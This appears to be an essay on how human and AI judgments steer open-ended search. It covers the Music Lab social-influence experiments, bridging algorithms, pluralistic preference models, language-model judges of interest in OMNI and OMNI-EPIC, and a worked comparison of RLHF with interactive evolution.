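DarwinTunes left out much of the social influence that shapes taste in ordinary life, and its researchers wanted to add it later. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) had already measured that influence in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They used a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

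The researchers randomly assigned each person to an independent group, which saw only the names of bands and songs, or to one of eight "worlds". People in a world also saw how often others in that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the experiment ran the same process eight times from the same starting point.

In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, each world listed them by number of downloads. Salganik and Watts (2009) give figures for the eight worlds in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs get equal shares of the downloads and approaches 1 if one song gets them all.

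| | Random order | Sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a person playing the most downloaded song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance of a person playing a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Inequality of downloads | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |

In the second experiment, inequality among independent listeners was only 0.19. Position in the list probably mattered so much because the median participant played just one song.

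To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's market share between every pair of worlds. If m is the share of song i, then for worlds j and k

uᵢ = average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs.

A song with 2% of downloads in one world and 8% in another differs by six percentage points. In both experiments, songs' shares varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second experiment, but the increase was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.06). The audiences also differed (36% female in the first experiment and 74% in the second), so comparisons within each experiment are more reliable than comparisons between them.

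A song's success depended partly on its quality, which Salganik and colleagues measured by its share among independent listeners. The best songs rarely did badly in the eight worlds and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Download counts help a listener choose, but the more listeners rely on them, the less the totals reflect what people would have liked on their own. Good songs may recover eventually. Coco Krumme, who worked on a later model of the data, told MIT News that the market takes a long time to settle and that the time the best songs need to reach the top varies by market. A search that discards unpopular artifacts would not give good ones that time.

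Someone running a search could hide the counts until people have judged an artifact. They could also keep several separate populations, each with its own audience, as the experiment did. If similar artifacts succeed in seven populations out of eight, early luck probably isn't the reason. But artifacts that suit the audiences' shared tastes would still succeed in all eight, so separate populations correct for luck without helping people with minority tastes.

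### Giving unpopular artifacts a chance

Another remedy is to reserve some places for artifacts chosen at random. Music Lab offers some indirect support. Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 people, who were mostly older and more international than the earlier participants. In the worlds with download counts, these people played 7.2 songs on average, compared with 3.5 before, and success seemed more predictable. The researchers suspect that people sampled so many songs that appealing ones could no longer go unnoticed. But there were only two such worlds this time, and the researchers had not assigned people to listen to more songs.

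Random exposure uses up attention, because most of what people see will be dull. Suppose one person in ten would love a certain artifact. The chance that none of ten random viewers would love it is 35% (0.9¹⁰), and with 30 viewers the chance falls to 4%. A search that produces a million artifacts a day would need 30 million views a day to show each one to 30 people, so it could show only a small sample to that many.

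An artifact that only a few people like also needs a way to survive. A program could choose a rater at random for each parent it needs and use that person's favourite. A group that makes up 20% of raters would then choose 20% of parents on average, without having to convince anyone else. This makes selection less reliable, because a careless or malicious rater sometimes makes the choice alone. A small group's taste can also disappear by chance. If 5% of raters share a taste and the program picks 20 parents, there is a 36% chance that none of them reflects that taste, so the program needs an archive from which it can bring back old favourites.

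### Separate lineages and niches

Branching on Picbreeder gave every user a separate lineage, so people with different tastes didn't have to agree on what to evolve. Separation can affect what evolves even if individual tastes stay the same. *The cultural evolution of distortion in music*, a 2025 modelling study, finds that how a musical trait evolves depends on how people sort themselves into groups and whom they copy.

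Splitting the lineages among separate groups also leaves fewer ratings for each group. DarwinTunes used about 34 ratings per generation. If its listeners had divided equally into ten groups, each with its own music, the same 85,533 ratings would have been enough for only about 250 generations per group, whereas the shared population kept improving for about 600. Isolated groups also lose the chance to build on one another's discoveries. Picbreeder let anyone branch from any image, which is how Stanley bred a car from someone else's alien face.

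However, open branching lets common biases shape every lineage. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) notes that artifacts passed from person to person reliably drift towards the learners' existing biases. Most of the evidence comes from simple chains of people, so it is less clear what happens in networks where people and AI systems build on one another's work.

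Quality-diversity search can keep several kinds of artifact in one population by giving each niche its own winner. It protects a minority taste only if the niches separate it from more popular ones. In the opening example, niches for loud and quiet music might put the guitar in one and the harpsichord and piano in the other. The guitar would survive, but the piano would beat the harpsichord by 6 to 5. Niches based on instrument would keep all three. The designer therefore has to know in advance which differences people care about, and spends effort on any niche that nobody wants.

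### A model for each taste

A machine-learning model can try to learn these differences from people's judgments. Instead of predicting one score for everybody, a pluralistic preference model predicts different scores for different people. One common design combines a few shared taste functions, r₁ to r_K, in proportions that vary from person to person:

score for person u = w_u1·r₁(x) + … + w_uK·r_K(x)

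Let r₁ be the metal fans' ratings and r₂ the baroque fans'. Someone with weights of 0.8 on r₁ and 0.2 on r₂ would give the guitar 7.4, the piano 6 and the harpsichord 2.6. The program has to learn only these two weights for each new person, so a few of that person's judgments may be enough.

Such a model preserves the disagreement, but the program still needs a rule for choosing parents. If it averages the two groups' scores, it selects the piano again. It also selects the piano if it compares each instrument's lower score and picks the highest, because the piano's lower score is 6 while the guitar's and the harpsichord's are both 1. To keep the guitar and the harpsichord, the program has to select each group's favourite separately and accept artifacts that the other group dislikes.

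Age, sex and country may be poor ways to define the groups. Prolific, a company that recruits participants for studies, reports from more than 100,000 human comparisons of AI outputs that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. If so, a model for each age group would miss almost all of the disagreement. Prediction of preferences also stalled at 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing between two options.

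Audiences can still differ a great deal. In Music Lab, a ballad called "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds in the second experiment, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds with the older, more international audience. The two audiences also came from different places and listened in different ways, so age and country may not explain the difference. Both findings favour inferring groups from what people choose. However, a model needs many judgments to detect a group, and it treats a taste shared by only a handful of people as random error.

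### Rewarding agreement across camps

Bridging methods take the opposite approach and look for things that people with different views both approve of. The best-known example is Community Notes, on the social network X, where volunteers write notes to correct or add context to posts and others rate whether the notes are helpful. The core of the published algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n:

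r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the overall average and i_u is how generously the user rates. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from rating patterns rather than from questions about politics. Their product is positive when the user and the note are on the same side of that scale. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and X shows the note widely only if i_n is high enough. The fitting procedure penalises large values of i_n more heavily than large values of f_n, so it attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where possible.

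Suppose the algorithm places 90 raters at f_u = +1 and 10 at −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, set μ and i_u to zero and ignore the penalties. The larger camp rates one note 1 and the smaller camp rates it 0, so its average is 0.9. Then

i_n + f_n = 1 and i_n − f_n = 0,

which gives i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0.5. Everyone rates a second note 0.8, so its i_n is 0.8 and its f_n is 0. Averaging prefers the first note, but bridging prefers the second because more votes from the same camp can't make up for the other camp's rejection.

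Bridging protects a minority from having the majority's favourites imposed on it, but it doesn't promote the minority's own favourites. With the two groups of music fans at +1 and −1, the guitar and the harpsichord each get an i_n of 5 and the piano gets 6, so bridging selects the piano, the same compromise as averaging did.

The problem is worse for things that only a minority can understand. Suppose five specialists rate a proof 1 and 95 other people, who can't follow it, rate it 0. If the specialists are at +1 and the others at −1, bridging raises the proof's score from an average of 0.05 to 0.5, which is still lower than the score of a pleasant puzzle that everyone rates 0.8. The penalties may also move the neutral point towards the larger group, which would reduce the specialists' influence further. Specialists can themselves be biased against novelty, but bridging would not correct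 that, because a high score would require their approval as well as everybody else's.

Agreement across camps seems a better requirement for releasing an artifact that will affect everyone than for choosing what to explore. A search could use i_n in human review and still let each group select its own parents. It could also use f_n to identify who might want to build on an artifact most people reject. This combination is an untested suggestion, and it would require the groups to tolerate research they find pointless, though not its release.

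## Can a language model stand in for human judgments of interest?

Voting and bridging both rely on human ratings, but people can rate only a small part of what a large search produces. Zhang and colleagues propose asking a language model instead. People constantly write about what fascinates or bores them, so a model trained on that writing may already be able to predict what they would find worth exploring.

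In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune described Innovation Engines, an earlier version of the idea that evolved images and used an image classifier as the judge. The classifier was a neural network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, and for each kind the search kept the image that the network labelled most confidently. This produced varied images without a person choosing them, but an image can resemble a known object without being interesting.

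### How OMNI picks the next task

OMNI, a method by Zhang and colleagues, trains an agent by giving it tasks, such as "collect wood", and rewarding it for completing them. The agent can't practise every possible task, so OMNI has to determine how often to set each one.

It starts by measuring which tasks the agent is currently learning. The program tests the agent regularly and keeps two running averages of its success rate on each task, one of which reacts faster to new results. After an adjustment that magnifies changes at low success rates,

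learning progress = |p_recent − p_gradual|

A task scores zero if the agent always fails or always completes it, because the two averages are equal. A task the agent is starting to forget scores highly, since the formula doesn't account for the direction of the change.

The program then gives a language model a description of the world, the tasks the agent already does well and some examples of good choices, and asks which other tasks are interesting. If the model labels a task boring, the program multiplies its weight by 0.001. Suppose learning progress gives "collect seven pieces of wood" a weight of 0.5, "make a stone pickaxe" 0.3 and "place a table" 0.2. If the model labels the wood task boring, the agent practises it about 0.1% of the time, the pickaxe 60% and the table 40%.

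Zhang and colleagues tested this in three simulated worlds. Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, had 15 tasks that the researchers counted as interesting, 90 boring ones that repeated those tasks with larger numbers, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. BabyAI had 1,364 tasks, in which an agent on a small grid follows chains of up to five instructions. AI2-THOR is a realistic kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed new ones during training and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The table gives medians over ten runs.

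| | Random tasks | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: tasks learned, of 105 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned, of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter: average success on the 105 tasks | 3% | 42% | 56% |
| BabyAI: tasks learned, of 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR: tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

An agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or more than 60% of the time in the kitchen. In Crafter, OMNI's agent hardly practised the boring tasks but still learned more of them than the other agents did, since an agent that can collect one piece of wood has already learned most of what it needs to collect seven.

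The kitchen result is harder to interpret because the two baselines drew on randomly generated tasks, some of which required the agent to reach up to ten different states in order, while GPT-4 suggested tasks like picking up a knife. So OMNI's advantage may come mostly from its tasks being easier rather than more interesting.

In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model did almost as well as an "oracle", a judge the researchers built to represent ideal choices. But the researchers had also decided what counted as interesting. The Crafter experiment shows that a language model can recognise "collect seven pieces of wood" as a repeat of "collect wood", which is useful because a simple measure of learning progress can't do this. It does not show that the model can choose between two new tasks.

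### Inventing tasks and the worlds to do them in

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extend the method to tasks that need their own environments. The system writes programs for a physics simulator, in which a small wheeled robot can drive, turn and jump. It starts with three tasks written by the researchers and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random task from the archive and retrieve the ones most similar to it, including failures.
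2. Ask a language model for a new task that is interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
3. Have a language model write the code for the environment and the reward, with up to five attempts to fix errors.
4. Compare the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive, and discard it if a language model judges it uninteresting.
5. Train a robot on it, starting from the controller that solved the most similar earlier task.
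6. Run a separate piece of generated code to check whether the robot succeeded.
7. Store the task as a success. If the robot failed, revise the task and try again, and after a set number of attempts store it as a failure.

Step 4 is necessary because the model that proposes a task sees only a small part of the archive and could propose one that is already in it. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher who gets an idea from a few papers and then searches the literature to check whether it is new.

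One run produced tasks such as crossing a bridge with gaps and moving segments, which combined two bridges that robots had already learned to cross. The robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge in step 4 rejected only one, so most of the selection in that run happened when the model wrote the proposals. In a longer run of 200 rounds, the researchers skipped the training and assumed that robots could learn every task, so that run shows which tasks the system can propose but not whether robots can learn them.

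Removing either the archive or every request for interesting tasks made the proposed tasks less varied, but this comparison used only three runs of each version. The full system also produced more tasks that were counted as learnable and interesting. However, a language model decided which ones were interesting, so the same kind of judge both guided the search and evaluated the results. Fifty people took part in a study, but they judged whether the robot had completed its task, not whether the task was interesting. Their judgments matched the system's in 72.7% of cases.

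### Stories and artificial life

Language models can also do the judging in quality-diversity search. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) uses them to judge short texts, including stories about a spy and a politician. The program picks a stored story at random and has a language model write a similar one. It then asks a model whether the new story is a good one on the requested topic, and takes the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the quality score. The model's answers to two more questions place the story between romance and horror, and its ending between happy and tragic. The story enters the archive if its niche is empty or if it has a higher quality score than the story already there.

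Over 2,000 rounds, this search filled more of the niches with good stories than a search for quality alone. People also rated a selection of the texts, and the researchers describe the agreement between people and models as reasonable. People had more say in this search than in OMNI-EPIC, because the researchers chose genre and ending as the differences that mattered. They also adjusted the boundaries between niches after reading the texts, so that a reader would notice the change from one niche to the next.

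Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, use an image-language model to search for simulations in which simple rules produce lifelike patterns, such as flocks or crawling blobs. The model converts each image or phrase into a list of numbers, so that a program can measure how similar they are. Their system, ASAL, uses these similarities in three ways. It can look for a simulation that matches a written description, for a varied set of simulations, or for one that keeps changing. To find one that keeps changing, it minimises

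average over T of max(T′ < T) similarity(image at T, image at T′)

The program compares each image with the most similar earlier one. If a simulation settles into a loop, every new image almost perfectly matches an earlier one, so the score is poor. The search found flocking patterns and artificial organisms that the researchers had not seen before.

This is novelty search with a learned distance function. An image-language model would probably represent all frames of static alike, so the search should no longer keep treating noise as new. The researchers acknowledge that the judgment is still subjective because it depends on which model they choose. They use the model as a proxy for a human observer because earlier work found that such models represent images much as people do. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the model can identify which differences people care about.

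### Do models and people find the same mathematics interesting?

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, recruited 63 people online to rate competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, after thinking about each one for at least a minute. Twelve language models rated the same 18 problems.

The researchers measured agreement with R², the share of the variation in average human ratings that a model's ratings account for. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across models. When they split the people into two random groups, one group's averages accounted for 0.72 of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore predicted average ratings about as well as another group of people would. However, the set had only 18 problems, and one of them was "What is 28 + 13?", which the researchers included to catch careless raters. If it stayed in the comparison,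 it would have raised the agreement, because nearly any judge would rate it low.

The models were worse at reproducing disagreement among people. Mishra and colleagues measured how many points, on average, they would have to move a model's ratings of a problem to match the spread of human ratings. The figure was 9.5 between two groups of people, 12.4 for Mistral 7B, the closest model, and about 21 for GPT-5. Mistral 7B is small and fairly old, so more capable models are not necessarily better at this.

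Models also tended to rate hard problems as interesting. Difficulty ratings accounted for 0.96 of the variation in interest ratings for OpenAI's o3, compared with an average of 0.47 for individual people. A model could thus predict average human interest fairly well just by recognising difficulty, but a search that relied on that model's ratings would drift towards problems that are hard and tedious.

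Language models' ratings of interest matched people's poorly on problems that language models wrote. People found many of these problems interesting, with average ratings around 60, but the best correlation between any model's ratings and theirs was only 0.336 (R² of about 0.11) and was not statistically significant. Models that agreed with people on human-written problems did not agree with them more on machine-written ones. The sample was small, but this is the most worrying result for open-ended search, which consists almost entirely of machine-made artifacts. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) points out that large tests of models as judges of novelty have mostly used ideas written by people.

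### Do they agree about research ideas?

*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) is the largest direct test of interest in research ideas. GPT-4 proposed collaborations to 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society, who rated 4,451 of the ideas for interest from 1 to 5. Gu and Krenn used "interesting" to mean worth further thought, whether or not the scientist would fund or pursue the idea. The group leaders gave 24.9% of these ideas a 4 or 5.

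GPT-4o then compared pairs of ideas without seeing any ratings, and the researchers turned its choices into a ranking. When a scientist had rated one idea 4 or 5 and another lower, GPT-4o ranked the higher-rated idea above the other 67% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-3.5 and 50% for guessing. On average, about 46% of the top five ideas in GPT-4o's ranking were highly rated, nearly double the overall rate. Using the ranking would save a scientist time, although more than half of the ideas it recommended were not highly rated.

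Several studies collected human judgments of qualities related to interest. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked experts to compare reports by automated research systems. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) had two people compare the originality of proposals, and *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) asked two experts which research questions were less obvious.

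| | What they judged | Models with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues, existing judges | Novelty | 43% and 49% | 61% |
| Bao and colleagues, judges trained on scientists' ratings | Novelty | 64% and 69% | 61% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Reports | 68% | 58% |
| *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* | Originality | 72% | – |
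| *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* | Non-obviousness | As low as 22% | 60% |

The results conflict, but the favourable ones come from small samples. The experts in *The Alien Space of Science* compared ten pairs of reports, and the 72% for originality comes from 60 comparisons that excluded ties. Bao and colleagues tested their judges on 5,000 pairs. (Their figure for agreement between people comes from conference reviewers judging different material.) They also found that models gave nearly every idea a score slightly above the middle of the scale, so the scores can hardly be used to rank ideas.

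Newer models have not clearly fixed the problem. In the study of non-obviousness, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the questions written by GPT-5.5 in 82% of cases, but the experts did not share that preference. The study suggests that model judges may reward phrases that point to a gap in knowledge without checking whether the gap matters.

### How much agreement would chance or popularity produce?

These percentages mean little without a baseline. In Gu and Krenn's study, a judge that called every idea uninteresting would agree with the scientists 75% of the time but never identify an interesting idea. Their ranking test avoids this problem by comparing high-rated ideas with low-rated ones.

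Chance can also be well above 50% in a test of pairs if people often call a tie. The two experts on non-obviousness divided their answers among three options, in proportions of 14%, 78% and 8% for one and 38%, 56% and 6% for the other. If they had given those answers at random, they would still have agreed on

0.14 × 0.38 + 0.78 × 0.56 + 0.08 × 0.06 ≈ 49%

of the questions. Their actual agreement of 60% is not much better, so these experts provide a shaky standard for judging a model.

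A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other just by predicting the majority's choice. Suppose that in every pair of reports, 70% of experts prefer the same one. A model that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with an individual expert 70% of the time. Two experts agree only when both are in the majority or both in the minority, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. *The Alien Space of Science* found similar rates, with 68% agreement between its model and an expert and 58% between two experts. Its model may therefore be good at predicting what most experts like without having better taste than an expert. If so, a search guided by it would neglect minority tastes, as voting does.

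A concept's fame is a poorer guide. The scientists in Gu and Krenn's study gave lower ratings to ideas built on heavily cited, well-connected concepts. When GPT-4 was given concept pairs that another program predicted would attract many citations, 23.3% of its ideas scored 4 or 5, compared with 25.2% for random pairs. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think picking fashionable topics would have worked.

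A small neural network did nearly as well as GPT-4o without reading the ideas. It used only statistics about the concepts, such as how often papers mention them together, and ranked the better idea higher 63% of the time. The network had an advantage because the researchers trained it on some of the scientists' ratings. Still, much of GPT-4o's performance may not require a deep understanding of the ideas.

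### Old taste and fixed taste

A language model might recognise something new as interesting even though it has learned what people used to like. This weakens the usual objection that such a model is a poor judge for an open-ended search, which is supposed to find things nobody has seen. For example, a model trained on texts from before the first fantail pigeon would have no record of anyone wanting one, but it might still have picked out a bird with an odd tail. Faldor and colleagues suggest that their judge could generalise beyond human data if it receives a growing archive of discoveries, but they say this needs study. The poor agreement on machine-written mathematics is some evidence against their suggestion.

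A more serious problem is that the judge doesn't change during a run. Someone who has seen a thousand tasks about kicking balls may lose interest in the genre, and someone who has learned a new branch of mathematics may start to care about problems that meant nothing to them before. The archive gives the model a record of what the system has already made, but the model's criteria for what matters stay the same. OMNI-EPIC also shows its judge only the nearest neighbours of each task, so a judge comparing a new ball game with ten similar ones can't tell whether the archive contains ten or a thousand.

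A model's judgments also depend on its training. Companies choose the text it learns from and then adjust its behaviour, often with a reward model that predicts human preferences. Two models can therefore judge differently for reasons unrelated to the public's taste. In the mathematics study, Mistral's models matched people's judgments of interest best but were mostly among the worst at matching their judgments of difficulty.

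### Can people keep the judge up to date?

Zhang and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a search optimises against it, and propose retraining it on new human judgments as often as necessary. Bao and colleagues' results suggest that such training can work. Existing judges did no better than chance at choosing the more novel idea, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained on scientists' ratings chose correctly 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. But retraining also passes on people's habits. The same scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new, so a judge trained on their willingness to adopt ideas would favour safe ones.

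Pooling ratings from several models is cheaper and can restore some of the disagreement that a single model's ratings lack. Mishra and colleagues pooled the ratings of three Mistral models and o3, and the result was 9.07 points from the spread of human ratings, as close as a second group of people came. A pool of GPT-5 and o3 was 20.6 points away, hardly better than either model alone, so the choice of models matters. Similar models are likely to miss the same things, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

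People could also audit the judge. If it agrees with them about 70% of the time, measuring that rate to within three percentage points takes about 900 comparisons. That is two and a half hours at ten seconds per comparison, or 150 hours at ten minutes each. A large project could manage 150 hours if it ran the audit only occasionally.

Finding artifacts the judge wrongly discarded takes much longer. If one in a thousand discarded artifacts would have fascinated people, an auditor has to examine about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Auditors who examine only what the judge kept will never find these mistakes. The artifacts also have to come from late in the run, because the judge may do well on early artifacts that resemble its training data and badly on later ones.

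### What people still decide during a run

In OMNI-EPIC, people wrote the prompts and the three starting tasks, and chose the robot and the simulator. People also wrote much of the text the language model learned from. All of this influences the search, and the comparison with a version that had no judge suggests that the judge changes what the system makes. But once a run starts, no person's opinion affects which task comes next.

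The Siberian fox breeders could add a class to their scale because they were watching the animals and noticed that the old classes no longer described them. If a fixed model with a fixed prompt does the judging, nobody will notice when its criteria stop fitting unless a person looks at what the system is producing.

Most comparisons between people and models can't show how much this matters, because they use a fixed set of problems or ideas. In Earle and colleagues' rerun of Picbreeder, a model's choices determined which images came next, and the model hardly beat random choice on visual variety. This is closer to a real test, but nobody corrected the model during the run.

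How much people direct the search depends on how often they look at the results and whether they can change the model that judges those results. A team that reviews a sample every day and retrains the model after disagreeing with its judgments still steers the search, though more slowly than a Picbreeder user does. If a team writes one prompt and leaves, the search keeps following the preferences reflected in that prompt and the model's training data, even if the team's own preferences change.

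## How does human selection differ from reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Chatbot developers also rely on people to choose between artifacts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a labeller reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, much as a Picbreeder user picks a picture. The Picbreeder user's pick becomes the parent of new pictures, while the labeller's pick becomes training data for a model that predicts such picks. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that this model predicts labellers would pick.

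### How RLHF works

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the method to agents in simulated worlds. People compared pairs of clips showing an agent's behaviour, so nobody had to write a formula for good behaviour. With language models, developers start by having the model write two answers to a prompt and asking a labeller which is better.

They then fit a reward model, which gives any answer y a score r(y). The Bradley-Terry formula connects the scores to the choices:

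P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will choose A half the time. If A scores one point higher, the prediction is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labellers' choices as well as possible. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has read.

Finally, the developers train the language model to write answers that score highly while staying close to its starting point. If π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it, training tries to maximise

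average r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how heavily training penalises that divergence. The best possible solution has a simple form, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses to train a model on people's choices without a separate reward model:

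π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z just makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.1, if one answer scores one point higher than another, the optimum multiplies the odds of giving the higher-scoring answer rather than the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Real training may stop well short of this optimum.

Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy gives the single highest-scoring answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would happen even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. A better reward model would therefore not be enough to preserve variety.

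### Five differences

The table compares the usual form of RLHF with interactive evolution on a site like Picbreeder.

| | RLHF | Interactive evolution with an archive |
|---|---|---|
| What does a choice act on? | A predictor, and through it all of one model's answers | One artifact, which becomes a parent |
| Do people see the newest artifacts? | Only when developers collect new labels | Yes, in every generation |
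| What happens to the losers? | Training makes them rarer | The archive keeps published ones, and anyone can breed from them |
| How many targets are there? | Usually one score for everybody | As many as there are users |
| Who can change direction midway? | The developers | Any user |

A label in RLHF affects answers to questions the labeller never saw, while a Picbreeder user's pick affected only the descendants of that picture. The labeller therefore has wider influence but less control. When Stanley was breeding aliens and noticed a picture that looked like a car, he could breed from that instead. A labeller who tires of a style can only vote against it in later comparisons, if the developers choose to collect any.

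Developers can ask people about a partly trained model's latest answers. The 2017 researchers showed people pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). But between rounds of labelling, only the reward model scores the language model's output. Developers can also go back to the model they started from, but this undoes all the training, whereas a Picbreeder user could return to one old picture without affecting anyone else's work.

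These differences come from how people set up the two methods. For example, interactive evolution without an archive also discards the candidates that people don't select, and the Living Image Project's voters shared one population.

### What RLHF does better

RLHF needs little human attention for the amount of behaviour it changes, because the reward model generalises. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* reports that the 2017 method could work with human feedback on as little as 1% of an agent's actions. Picbreeder needed a person to pick images in every generation, and those picks did not produce a system that could draw a good picture by itself.

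*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 in this way. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and they preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. InstructGPT had also learned from example answers that people wrote, so the improvement did not come from the preference labels alone.

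*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that models trained with RLHF generalise well to new prompts, although their answers vary less. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical support for this generalisation. It proves that the error from having only n examples shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so four times as many examples halve the bound on the error. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the data cover the important ones. An open-ended search is likely to break the second assumption, because it keeps making artifacts with features that nobody has labelled.

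Many tasks also don't benefit from variety. Someone who asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller wants the correct number, and an archive of different doses would be dangerous. For such questions, training is meant to make the answers that people reject rarer.

### How a slight edge becomes dominance

Suppose readers like rhymed poems and free verse equally, and the starting model writes each half the time. In quick comparisons, labellers pick the rhymed poem 52% of the time, perhaps because rhymes are easy to notice. The difference could also be due to chance, since even if labellers had no preference, about one in five sets of 1,000 comparisons would favour one style or the other by at least this much.

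If 52% of labellers prefer a rhymed poem and 48% an unrhymed one, the reward model scores the rhymed poem higher by ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08 points. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that, at the optimum for two outcomes like these, the probability of each is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by p^(1/β), where p is the share of labellers who preferred it. If both kinds of poem start out equally likely, the odds of a rhymed one are therefore (0.52/0.48)^(1/β).

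| β | Rhymed poems | Free verse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 2% |

At β = 1, the model's output matches the labels. At β = 0.02, free verse almost disappears, although readers like it just as much. Collecting more labels would remove a preference in the labels that arose by chance, but not one that came from labellers' habits.

Evolution can also turn a slight preference into near-uniformity. If rhymed poems in a breeding population with no archive leave 52 offspring for every 48 left by an equal number of free-verse poems, the odds of rhyme are multiplied by 0.52/0.48 in each generation. After 50 generations, 98% of the poems rhyme, the same share as at β = 0.02, because 1/0.02 is 50. Having people choose the parents directly doesn't protect the less popular style.

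An archive preserves both styles. In a quality-diversity search with one niche for each style, the best rhymed poem and the best free-verse poem never compete, so the 52% preference for rhyme doesn't affect whether free verse survives. If the search picks parents evenly from the two niches, half the new poems will be variations on free verse. On a site like Picbreeder, people might breed from rhymed poems slightly more often, but every published free-verse poem would still be available to branch from.

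### Do labellers prefer typical text?

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that labellers are systematically biased towards familiar, predictable text. They measured how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model gives it. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no preference training.

In 6,874 pairs of answers from a set of human ratings, where both answers to a prompt had the same rating for correctness, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher rating than an answer one standard deviation less typical, depending on the base model. In four sets of preference data, one of them labelled by GPT-4 rather than people, base models also gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62%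 of pairs.

The pairs matched on correctness may still have differed in other ways. Typical text is often clearer, and a clear answer is more helpful than an equally correct but confusing one. Some of what *Verbalized Sampling* counts as bias may therefore be good judgment.

If the bias is real, it adds α · ln π_ref(y) to an answer's score, where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

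π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(true quality/β)

Suppose two jokes are equally funny and the base model produces the stock one 60% of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the trained model produces the stock joke 1.5⁶ ≈ 11 times as often as the other, or 92% of the time. These values are only illustrative. The researchers' estimates of α can't be inserted directly into the formula, because they are based on the average probability per word or word fragment, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

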